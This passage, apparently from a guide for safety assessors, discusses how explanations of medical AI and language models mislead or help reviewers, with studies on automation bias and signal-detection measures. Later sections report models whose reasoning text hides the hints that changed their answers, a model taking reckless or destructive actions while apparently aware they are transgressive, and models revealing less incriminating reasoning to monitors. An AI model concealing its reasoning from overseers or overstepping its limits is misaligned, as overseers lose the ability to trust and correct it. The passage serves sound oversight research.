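None of these cases comes from a regulator's decision to approve a product, and DeGrave and colleagues studied research networks that they had trained themselves. There is little evidence on deployment, as only four of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review took place in real or nearly real patient care. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while they assessed patients for COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study reported better diagnoses of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. An assessor cannot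 infer from either result what the physicians would have done with a faulty model.

The lack of documented cases in which an explanation misled reviewers during an approval is weak evidence that such cases do not occur. A regulator who approved a faulty network because of a convincing heatmap might never find out unless the fault caused visible harm. Even then, an investigator could connect the harm to the heatmap only if someone had recorded what the reviewers saw and what they concluded.

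## Presenting the explanation and running the review

An explanation that has passed its technical tests still has to be presented to the reviewer as a page, a chart or a screen, and the developer who designs it may never have written for such a reader. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy on explanations would make up for this lack of training in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. Their 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and 63% of the class had some experience as data scientists.

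Each participant received a trained network for a cheap screening device that nurses or volunteers would use in mobile clinics. The network grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The participants had to write a general explanation of the device and an explanation of a single result. Together these were about eight hours' work.

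In the first experiment, 124 participants each worked under one of six versions of the policy. Some read one sentence that called for plain language and clear explanations, and others also read a list of specific requirements. Some versions said the policy was meant to help people work with AI, some said it was meant to preserve their dignity, and some gave no purpose. Neither the list nor the stated purpose made much difference. In the second experiment, 70 participants received the longer policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, though only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm and only 20% explained which personal data the network used.

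Most of the explanations were still of little use to their readers. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of them required knowledge of machine learning. Almost half the explanations of single results highlighted parts of the eye without describing what the highlighting meant, and one participant printed the attribution scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Enforcement reduced only one common failing, a lack of context such as what the patient should do next. Even that improvement may have had another cause, because Nahar and colleagues also told participants in the second experiment that their readers were nurses and patients, whereas participants in the first had to choose the readers themselves.

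The researchers judged quality without asking nurses or patients to read the pages, and a company would normally have clinicians to consult. Even so, the results are a warning to any assessor who checks explanations against a list of required contents, because a page can contain every item and still mean nothing to a nurse.

*The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025) appears to analyse the first of these experiments, so it is not independent confirmation. The longer policy asked for evidence that the explanation served its purpose, and 28% of the participants who read this requirement claimed to have met it. Among participants given the short policy, which did not contain the requirement, 58% made the same claim. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a developer's claim that an explanation works for its readers.

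### Readers' understanding and the amount of detail

Readers misjudge explanations too. *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 clinicians about AI analyses of retinal scans. Twenty worked in eye care and seven were oncologists, whose patients may suffer eye damage from cancer drugs. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians' understanding varied across six types of output, and they often overestimated how well they understood. Asking reviewers whether an explanation was clear is therefore a poor test. It is better to ask a question with a right answer, such as which reading would have to change for the network to change its advice.

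Adding detail to an explanation that a reader finds hard to understand can make the problem worse. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without help and then ten with each of four versions of an AI system, the simplest of which gave only a label.

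| What the system showed | Change in accuracy, compared with the label alone (points) |
|---|---|
| Label and probabilities | +0.5 |
| Label, probabilities and tumour location | −7.3 |
| The same, with high- and low-confidence areas for the location | −6.8 |

Clinicians did better with each of the four versions than with no help, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Every clinician saw the versions in the same order, from least to most detail, so tiredness or harder images could also explain the later drop.

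Ud Din and colleagues count this study as evidence about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But clinicians agreed with the system slightly less when they saw the most detailed version than when they saw only the label. They also took longer and found the system harder to understand, so the extra detail may have confused them. Because the system was right about 81% of the time, clinicians who disagreed with it more often would usually lose accuracy.

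### Writing the explanation

The note that names the reader, the decision and the safety question determines most of what belongs on the page. The developer then has to write it in terms the reader already uses. The two texts below explain the same output of an invented weaning network, in which a score above 0.5 means that the patient should stay on the ventilator. A developer might first write this:

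> SHAP summary, patient 0417. Base value 0.31. PEEP +0.24, RASS +0.13, FiO2 +0.06, other features +0.04. f(x) = 0.78, class 1.

An intensive-care consultant could use this version more easily:

> The network rates this patient as not ready to come off the ventilator. Compared with a typical patient, the pressure between breaths (10 cmH₂O) and deep sedation raised its score most. Changing either one alone to a typical value did not alter the rating, but changing both did. This does not show that the patient is unready, or that lowering the pressure would help. The network's inputs do not include how strongly the patient coughs. The sedation score needs checking because the last entry is five hours old.

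The second text leaves out the smaller scores, which the developer can put on another page. It reports a test of the explanation and ends with something the consultant can check in a minute. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a reason for including such a check. It predicts that explanations will reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to engage with the task, and will have little effect when the task is already easy.

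A language model can draft the plain version, but it may also make a strange result sound sensible. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, used one to describe which visual patterns an image network had responded to. In a picture of a cheeseburger, the network found the third most relevant pattern in the French fries. The language model had named this pattern "wooden cylindrical objects", but it wrote that fries often accompany cheeseburgers and so reinforced the prediction. This may be true, but a safety engineer would want to know that the same part of the network also responds to matchsticks and pipes. The developer should keep the original finding beside the rewritten one. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the texts, which tests how well the texts read.

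The statement of what the output does not show also needs careful wording. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, researchers marked influential regions of eye photographs with boxes and warned the ophthalmologists that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. This warning was specific enough to affect how a doctor reads a box. A general warning may do much less, as it did for the law students who accepted the biased bail model. A warning can even increase reliance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people relied more on a decision aid when they learned why it made errors. It therefore seems safer to tell readers what to do about a limitation than only to explain why it exists.

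### Choosing the cases and planting faults

If the developer picks the cases, the reviewers will probably see the ones that look good. The developer and the assessor should agree on a rule for choosing cases before anyone looks at the explanations. For the weaning network, the rule might be to take every patient in the test data whom the network wrongly rated as ready, up to 20, and to draw 20 correctly rated patients at random. If engineers have grouped the errors into clusters, the rule can require at least one case from each. Kůr and colleagues drew their eight test images with a fixed random seed, so anyone can repeat the draw.

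The rule should also cover exclusions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians answered questions with the help of a language model that cited sources. The researchers left out 249 of 2,207 questions because each had more than five cited passages and would have taken too long to read. They then checked whether this had made the model look better or worse. Its accuracy was 89.6% on the excluded questions and 86.4% on the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who leaves out patients with missing readings could make the same check.

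Genuine errors may be too few or too similar to test the reviewers properly, so the assessor should also seed faults. One kind pairs a faulty network with a true explanation, such as a network trained to rely on the patient's bay number and a ranking that shows this. It tests whether reviewers notice a problem that the explanation reveals. Another kind pairs a sound output with an explanation from a different patient's case, which tests whether reviewers notice that the reasons do not fit.

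A review that includes no wrong outputs can miss a severe weakness. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. The wrong ratings reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

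Results for faulty and sound cases should also be kept separate. Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026), in *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, tested two displays for a system that predicts sepsis. One gave a fixed summary of the important inputs, and the other let clinicians explore the model interactively. Seventeen clinicians assessed three patients with each display, and the system's prediction was wrong for one of the three. Average accuracy was about the same, at 72.5% and 74.5%, but the clinicians moved towards the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy fell most, by 40 points, when the interactive display accompanied a false alarm.

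In a safety review, it seems fairer for the assessor to tell reviewers that the set contains planted faults, without saying how many. The 46 physicians in the language-model experiment did not know that some answers and citations were wrong, which is closer to ordinary use. Reviewers who have been warned will be more suspicious, so they will probably notice more faults than a busy clinician would. The assessor should identify the planted cases afterwards, so that nobody mistakes them for real findings about the network.

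### Recording the expert's own judgement first

For each case, the reviewer should write down a judgement before seeing the network's output, after seeing it, and again after seeing the explanation. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from the system or from the reviewer.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows why unaided judgements matter when measuring automation bias. When the AI system displayed a wrong diagnosis, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched it in 93 observations (77.5%). In 81 of these, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had already been wrong, so the pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one only 12 times. Without the unaided diagnoses, the 77.5% would have looked like severe automation bias. Bergomi and colleagues' study of COVID-19 admissions had no unaided judgements for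 comparison.

Reviewers may also be harder to mislead if they form their own judgment before seeing the explanation. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI. They relied on the system more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

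The study also gives a reason to choose reviewers who know the field. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%. Adding a written explanation increased the loss to 21.1%. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing, while clinicians resisted wrong advice. A manager or regulator without clinical training may react more like the laypeople when reviewing a medical network. The reviewers should also be independent of the project. In the study that marked eye photographs with boxes, three of the six ophthalmologists were among the study's authors.

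When the explanation is a heatmap, reviewers can begin by marking the regions they would use themselves. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists do this on scans of patients with a muscle disease, then compared their marks with the network's heatmaps. Agreement shows only that the heatmap is plausible, but a mismatch is a reason to cover the region where they differ and check whether the network's output changes.

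### Predicting the network's next output

The assessor can test reviewers' understanding directly by showing them several cases with explanations, then asking them to predict the network's output for a new case, whether or not that output is correct. A consultant who understands that the network relies too much on the bay number should be able to predict that it will rate a sick patient in bay 4 as ready.

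The value of the test depends on which new cases are chosen. Suppose the network agrees with the consultant on 24 of 30 new patients. A consultant who has learned nothing about the network can score 80% by giving a personal judgement each time. Only the six patients on whom they disagree can show whether the consultant understands the network. A better test would use 15 patients on whom the two agree and 15 on whom they disagree, and would also be given to reviewers who have seen the outputs without explanations. If both groups do equally well, the explanations have not improved the consultants' understanding of the network.

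An explanation can be wrong about the network even when the consultant scores well. If the network uses the bay number but the consultant believes it uses the ventilator mode, the consultant will still predict every output correctly as long as the two vary together. The new cases should therefore include some where they don't.

### Recording dissent

A panel's single verdict can hide its most useful opinion. In Fredriksdotter and colleagues' experiment, 86% of clinicians with intensive-care experience resisted the wrong prediction with either display. Among the less experienced, 50% resisted it with the fixed summary and only 20% with the interactive display. Together with the overall rates, these percentages imply that there were seven experienced clinicians and ten others, and that six of the seven but only two of the ten resisted the wrong prediction with the interactive display. If all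 17 had voted as a panel on one such case, they would have accepted the error by nine votes to eight.

Reviewers should therefore write down their judgements separately before discussing them. The record of one case might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 17 of 40, drawn at random from the network's errors |
| Reviewer's own judgement | Not ready, fairly confident |
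| Reviewer's prediction of the output | Not ready |
| Network's output | Ready |
| Judgement after the output | Not ready, less confident |
| Judgement after the explanation | Not ready; objects to the network |
| Reason | The bay number is the third most important input |
| Panel's view | Four of five reviewers accept the explanation |
| Developer's reply | Changing only the bay number reversed the output for 9 of 20 patients |
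| Outcome | Objection upheld; retrain without the bay number |

The last two rows matter most. The developer should answer an objection with a test if possible, and the record should state whether the reviewer accepted the answer. The assessor needs to see any objection that stays open, even if everyone else on the panel disagrees with it.

### Formats that make reviewers compare

Some designers try to reduce automation bias by changing what the system displays. The two designs with positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review came from one Italian-led group. In both, doctors looked for broken vertebrae in X-rays. They seem promising, but the original papers support them less strongly than the review does.

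Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, added a deliberate obstacle to quick agreement, which they call friction. Sixteen orthopaedists each examined 18 X-rays. For each one, the doctor first recorded a diagnosis. The system then showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that did not, but gave no verdict. The doctor then made a final decision.

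The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The review describes this improvement as significant, but the paper reports it was not (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. None of the six trainees became more accurate, although they rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did.

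In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists recorded a diagnosis for each of 18 difficult X-rays, then the system showed them one heatmap in favour of a fracture and another against it. Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because they had too much to take in. Heatmaps have the weakest record of the formats in the review, so the way explanations are arranged may matter as much as their type.

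Neither system gave a verdict, so the doctors had no wrong recommendation to follow. This probably prevents one kind of automation bias, but neither experiment compared the design with ordinary advice that was sometimes wrong. A safety review can easily borrow the approach. The assessor can ask for the strongest evidence that the network is using a proper cue and the strongest evidence that it is using a shortcut, and give reviewers both before they decide.

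Similar cases and counterfactuals also have mixed results outside these designs. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap, but the participants were not medical experts. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more willing to adopt the AI's answer when it was right if they saw examples rather than attributions. But people who saw examples were between 1 and 25 points worse than those who saw no explanation at relying on themselves when they should have. The intensive-care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* rated the usefulness of influential training cases at only 1.4 out of 4 on average.

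Concept explanations have the advantage of using the expert's vocabulary. In a study of pregnancy ultrasound scans, 46 clinicians from six hospitals found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three-quarters of cases. Ud Din and colleagues rate this study at low risk of bias. In a prostate MRI study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly. In another, seven radiologists understood concept explanations better and scored the scans more accurately with them. The two prostate studies differed in other ways, so the format may not fully explain the difference in results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear how different explanation formats affect medical decisions. A developer who can choose between formats should test them with the intended reviewers.

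### Measuring whether the explanations helped

In this hypothetical test, two similar panels review the same 40 cases, 20 with seeded faults and 20 without faults. One panel sees only the network's outputs, and the other also sees the explanations. Each panel either accepts a case or flags it as faulty.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases flagged | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
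| Sound cases flagged | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All cases accepted | 26 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The developer could truthfully report that explanations raised acceptance from 65% to 80% and halved false alarms. But the panel with explanations also accepted 14 faulty cases, while the panel without them accepted 10.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. It assumes that every case arouses some degree of suspicion, that faulty cases arouse more on average, and that a reviewer flags a case when suspicion passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty cases and for sound ones, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out for people who work with a decision aid. If d′ is zero, reviewers cannot tell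 faulty cases from sound ones at all. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of faulty cases flagged, F is the share of sound cases flagged, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Without explanations, d′ = z(0.5) − z(0.2) = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84. With them, d′ = z(0.3) − z(0.1) = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76.

The threshold, c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, rises from 0.42 without explanations to 0.90 with them. In this example, the explanations hardly affected how well reviewers could tell sound cases from faulty ones, but made them much more reluctant to object. Reviewers were 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6 times as likely to accept a sound case as a faulty one without explanations, and 0.90 / 0.70 = 1.29 times as likely with them. Given these likelihood ratios and starting odds of 4 to 1 that a case is sound, an acceptance would raise the probability that it is sound from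 80% to 86% without explanations, but only to 84% with them.

If a panel flags none or all of the cases of one kind, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the number of cases. A panel that flagged none of 20 sound cases would then have a rate of 0.5 / 21, or 2.4%.

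Twenty cases of each kind are too few to measure a small change. For n faulty and n sound cases, the standard error of d′ is approximately

√{ H(1 − H) / [n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n φ(z(F))²] }

where φ is the height of the normal curve. This gives 0.42 without explanations and 0.48 with them. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.01 to 1.67 and from −0.19 to 1.70. For the change of −0.08, the interval runs from −1.34 to 1.18, so the explanations could have made the reviewers much worse or much better at telling the cases apart. Narrowing this interval to 0.5 either way would take about 130 faulty and 130 sound cases. Using more reviewers would help less than it seems, because a fault that one person finds hard to see will probably be hard for the others too.

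The panel with explanations flagged 6 of 20 faulty cases, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 15% to 52%. Even at the upper end, the panel would miss nearly half of such faults, so the assessor should not rely on it to catch them.

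## Explanations of language models for safety reviewers

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, while a network that reads X-rays or hospital records needs a separate explanation method. Any reviewer can read those sentences, but interpreting attribution scores takes training. However, a heatmap over a patient's ribs at least looks odd to someone who knows anatomy, while a language model can write a sensible explanation whatever led to its answer.

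Suppose a language model reads the notes of a patient on a ventilator and recommends leaving the tube in. The developer could show a reviewer any of the following:

- A *reason written after the answer*, such as "The patient is still deeply sedated."
- The *reasoning text*, also called a chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer. It may run to several pages and include ideas that the model then drops.
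- *Feature labels*, short descriptions that researchers or other models attach to patterns in the network's internal activity. If a pattern labelled "deep sedation" was active while the network processed the notes, the developer might present this as evidence that sedation affected the recommendation.

A reason written after the answer can't have influenced it. The reason may still be correct, but it may also be the justification any competent doctor would write from the same notes. To test it, the developer can change the sedation entry and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, sedation was not decisive, although the model may have had other sufficient grounds. The developer should also change details that the reason leaves out, such as the patient's bay number. If this changes the recommendation but the stated reason is still sedation, the reason omits something that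 affected the recommendation.

Reasoning text is more likely to be faithful because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the answer can depend on the text. But the answer can also depend directly on the notes the model was given, through computation that isn't written out.

### Testing reasoning text with hints

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested reasoning text in 2025 by planting hints in exam questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It works as follows:

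1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changes, and changes to C.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning text acknowledges that the answer relied on the hint.

If the hint changed 30 of 100 answers to C, and the text acknowledged the hint in 21 of those 30 cases, the score would be 70%. The other 70 questions would not count.

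Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options and changed few answers. The other five gave these results.

| Hint | Answers changed to match it | Reasoning text acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
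| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better.

According to Young, the 2025 study found much lower acknowledgement rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned this in their text less than 2% of the time. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. The higher figure therefore does not establish that reasoning text has become far more faithful since the 2025 study.

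The score also depends heavily on how the text is judged. Young's main judge, another language model, assessed whether the answer depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for keywords, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the main judge. A text that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds would pass the keyword search but might not satisfy the judge. The stricter standard seems better for safety work because a reviewer needs to know what changed the answer, not just what the model read.

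Some of the unacknowledged cases may be coincidences. A model sometimes changes its answer when the wording around a question changes, and the new answer may happen to match the hint. If such coincidences occurred in 2% of the 5,976 runs with the earlier-conversation hint, they would account for about 120 of the 650 changed answers. Excluding those, the acknowledgement rate would be about 44% instead of 35.5%. A developer who repeats the experiment should include a control in which an irrelevant sentence replaces the hint.

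In a safety review, the reasoning text will often mention nothing improper, and the reviewer must decide how strongly this suggests that the answer is sound. On Young's average, the text fails to acknowledge an influential hint 30.3% of the time. If it never acknowledged a hint that had no influence, the lack of an acknowledgement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.303 = 3.3 in favour of a sound answer. This would raise the probability that the answer is sound from, say, 80% to 93%. For the earlier-conversation hint, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability would rise only to 86%. These rates come from hints planted in exam questions, so a developer would have to measure them again for the faults that matter in the intended use.

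Reviewers who see only the final response have even less information. In a rougher keyword analysis, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The final response may leave out the hint because the question only asked for an answer. But a developer who measures the faithfulness of reasoning text cannot use the result to support an explanation in the final response.

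### Newer models and information from tools

Many language models now work as agents that fetch emails, records and other documents through software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether where a cue comes from matters, using 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

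Each cue revealed a person's preference, such as for liberal or conservative views, before the model answered a question on which that preference could matter. The cue appeared in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among the answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how many came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

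All 15 models stated this decision in their text less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between tool and user-message cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

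Each question had two sides, and averaged across the models, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the cue, depending on the condition. Some of them probably matched by coincidence, which may affect these figures too. The results are still a reason for caution when assessing an agent in a hospital or a control room. Such an agent would get most of its information through tools, so a developer who tests it only with hints typed into the question may overestimate how much its reasoning text reveals.

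Unfaithful reasoning text also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, though each explanation could look sound by itself. An assessor can test a medical model the same way by asking whether a patient is ready for extubation and, separately, whether the patient still needs the ventilator.

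A model's good test results do not show that its reasoning text is faithful. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step of a reasoning text depended on the steps before it. They divided this dependence into a part D₂, from the earlier steps that logically support the new one, and a part D₁, from all the others. The unfaithful share is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

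If a step draws 7 units of information from steps that support it and 3 from steps that do not, the share is 0.3. On math problems and questions that required several facts, the researchers found only a weak or inconsistent relation between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. Unfaithfulness at the final step was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, so low-confidence cases may deserve a closer look. The measure covers only dependence between written steps, so it would probably miss a hint in the question that affected the answer directly.

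### Labels for internal features

Feature labels could reveal influences that the model's own text leaves out. Researchers often begin with a sparse autoencoder, which represents the network's internal activity as many features, most of them inactive at any moment. To label a feature, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label, but it is a guess that needs testing.

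One way to test a feature's label is to have a person or a model use only the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, then compare the predictions with its real activity. Another is to turn the feature off, or increase it, and see whether the output changes as the label would suggest.

A convincing label can fail both tests. In an invented example, the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly all describe heavily sedated patients, so the researchers label the feature "deep sedation". They then check 1,000 new passages.

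| Passages | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 about deep sedation | 45 | 5 |
| 950 about other things | 190 | 760 |

"Drug dose" would be a better label for the feature than "deep sedation". The feature is active in 90% of the passages about deep sedation, but only 45 of the 235 passages that activate it, or 19%, are about deep sedation. The rest mention doses of other drugs. The researchers missed this because they had looked only at the passages that activated the feature most strongly. They should have drawn passages from its whole range of activity.

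They then turn the feature off while the model assesses 100 sedated patients, and the recommendation changes for three of them. Turning off randomly chosen features of similar strength also changes about three recommendations. The corrected label may describe the feature well, but the reviewer learns almost nothing from it about why the model recommended leaving the tube in.

A missing label is also only weak evidence that the network doesn't use a concept. If no feature is labelled "bay number", the network may still use the bay number through several unlabelled features, or through one with a misleading label.

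### What system cards report

When leading laboratories release a major new model, they publish a *system card*, a document that describes tests of the model's abilities and risks. Recent cards use reasoning text and evidence from inside the network, as well as tests of behaviour.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 account of Claude Mythos 5, the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and analyses of its internals "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The account also notes that reasoning about being graded does not always appear in words, so a reviewer who read only the text would have missed some of it.

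"Aware" is an interpretation of internal activity, just as "deep sedation" was. To weigh this interpretation, an assessor would need to know how often the same activity occurs during permitted actions and whether changing it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic based its overall comparison on behavioural tests, in which Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The claim about awareness affects how one interprets the bad actions, but not the evidence that they occurred.

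An assessor also has to check which version of a model a system card describes. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model in two configurations with different safeguards. Test results for one configuration may not hold for the other.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, describes the limits of reasoning text. Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in the text, and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI still monitors the text, but calls this an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on alignment, meaning training that makes the model behave as intended. It wants auditors to develop methods that go beyond reading the text.

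The overview reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. An assessor should ask how much the flags depended on reasoning text, because a model whose text reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

System cards also quote from reasoning text. After Astra's release, OpenAI added excerpts to the system card to illustrate cases its tests had flagged. Such excerpts help readers understand what a category of misbehaviour means, but an assessor would need a random sample to judge how typical the cases are.

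### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders rarely get enough access to check such evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had more access than most. It reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, March 2026).

The public saw much less of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether explanations were faithful, but it shows how confidentiality can limit what readers can verify. Although METR could publish its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

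METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, since readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgement. But they still can't test other interpretations of the redacted evidence, and METR notes that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

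Wider access to a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and other unpublished data led METR to disagree publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models available in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Assessors of a safety case that relies on reasoning text or feature labels should likewise have access to the full record and be able to run new tests, even if the public version must omit some of the record.

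### The effect of written explanations on readers

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether written explanations help people decide when to accept a language model's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75% of them, and half the participants also saw written explanations.

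In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, one saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw no explanation.

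The last column of the table shows d′, a measure of how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones, calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | None | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 |
| Used cars | Written | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 |
| Factual claims | None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Factual claims | Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
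| Factual claims | Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

In the car experiment, explanations significantly increased acceptance of correct advice and raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points. They did not detectably change how often people rejected wrong advice. Because most of the advice was right, people could improve just by agreeing more often. In the other experiment, explanations did not significantly affect whether people used right or wrong verdicts, although people rated them more helpful (3.8 and 3.9 out of 5) than the verdict and score alone (3.3).

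Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reviewer might similarly give too much weight to agreement between a model's reasoning text and its final explanation, which both come from the same model.

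Written explanations may also discourage checking. In the experiment with factual claims, 83% of the group without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with them. Those who skipped some of the evidence could miss odd mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the materials, which include a claim that 82% of gun owners support background checks. One explanation misquoted the claim as 18% but still described the evidence as a perfect match. Because the verdict was correct, a reviewer who checked only the verdict would have missed the error.

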